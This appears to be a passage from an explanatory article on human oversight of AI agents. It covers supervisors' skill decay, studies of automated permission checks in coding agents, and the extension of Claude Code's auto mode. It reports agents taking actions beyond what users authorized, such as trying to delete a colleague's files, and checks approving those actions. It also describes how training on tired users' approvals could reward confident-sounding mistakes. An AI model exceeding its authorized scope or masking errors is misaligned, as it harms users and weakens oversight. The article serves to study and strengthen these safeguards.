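Removing most prompts may also make people worse at answering the few that remain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent gradually weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. An agent acts faster than its user can follow, and because most of its actions turn out well, the user stops looking closely. The user also does less of the work by hand, and so loses some of the skill needed to recognize a mistake.

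The argument is old. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators of automated systems get the least practice for the rare emergencies when they are needed most. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, this training rewards agents for sounding confident, which makes their mistakes even harder to notice.

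One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to consider, while an agent's user must authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better-trained agents will eventually need no supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on poor approvals could make agents worse. Their evidence for declining skills comes from several kinds of automated systems, and much of the evidence on coding agents is self-reported by users.

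Their argument also applies to Claude Code's automated check. A user who has not read a command for weeks may suddenly get a prompt because the check has blocked three actions in a row. The situation is likely to be unusual, and the user will have to work out what the agent has been doing before they can answer the prompt.

The paper suggests letting users review related actions together, asking for their judgment before showing the agent's recommendation, and having people regularly do some of the work without AI. Organizations could also plant errors to test whether reviewers notice them, much as Anthropic did in its trial. Most of these measures take time. If delegation saves 14 minutes per run, as in the receipts example, a user who does one task in ten by hand to stay in practice loses a tenth of the saving. Reviewing actions in groups may save time, and users reject plans at a high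 rate, which suggests that people pay more attention when a decision covers a meaningful piece of work.

### One more sentence in the request

In independent stress tests, automated checks in several coding agents let through many actions that went beyond what users had authorized. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested a remedy: adding one sentence to each request saying what the agent could change.

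In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The user was allowed to delete only their own files, but the request did not include this limit, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. Of the 143 unauthorized actions in the study, 132 broke limits like this one, which were in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. Stronger models did not reliably help, since even an excellent model can't account for a limit that nobody has mentioned.

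| Claude Code | Original request | With one added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions that the check approved | 67% | 8% |
| Authorized actions that the check blocked | 42% | 2% |
| Tasks that ended with unauthorized changes, out of 128 | 13 | 0 |
| Tasks that ended with the correct result | 25% | 94% |

The first two rows compare the check's judgments of the same recorded actions, and the last two come from running the tasks again. The added sentence affected the agent as well as the check, and with it Claude Code attempted no unauthorized actions.

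If the sentence takes 20 seconds to write, adding it to all 128 requests takes 43 minutes and prevents 13 unwanted changes. That saves time if each change takes more than about 3 minutes to reverse, even without counting the other tasks that now end correctly.

The result is probably somewhat better than users could achieve, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key. Those sentences were always complete and correct, while a user might forget to mention the colleague's files. The tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, which helps explain why the check blocked 42% of authorized actions here but only 0.4% of harmless ones in Anthropic's everyday work. The first row is based on only 24 unauthorized actions by Claude Code, although the checks in the other two agents also improved greatly.

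### From code to other work

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published results for auto mode cover only Claude Code, so they may not apply to an agent that handles email or books travel. Programmers can often restore what an agent has deleted because they keep earlier versions of their code, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. The same 11% miss rate could therefore lead to larger losses outside programming.

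Some of the criteria would carry over. Claude Code's check already blocks the agent from sending sensitive details to other people unless the user has authorized sharing those details with that recipient. If the model counted a home address as sensitive, a similar criterion could have stopped an agent from giving one to someone buying a keyboard, without the seller having to think of the rule in advance.
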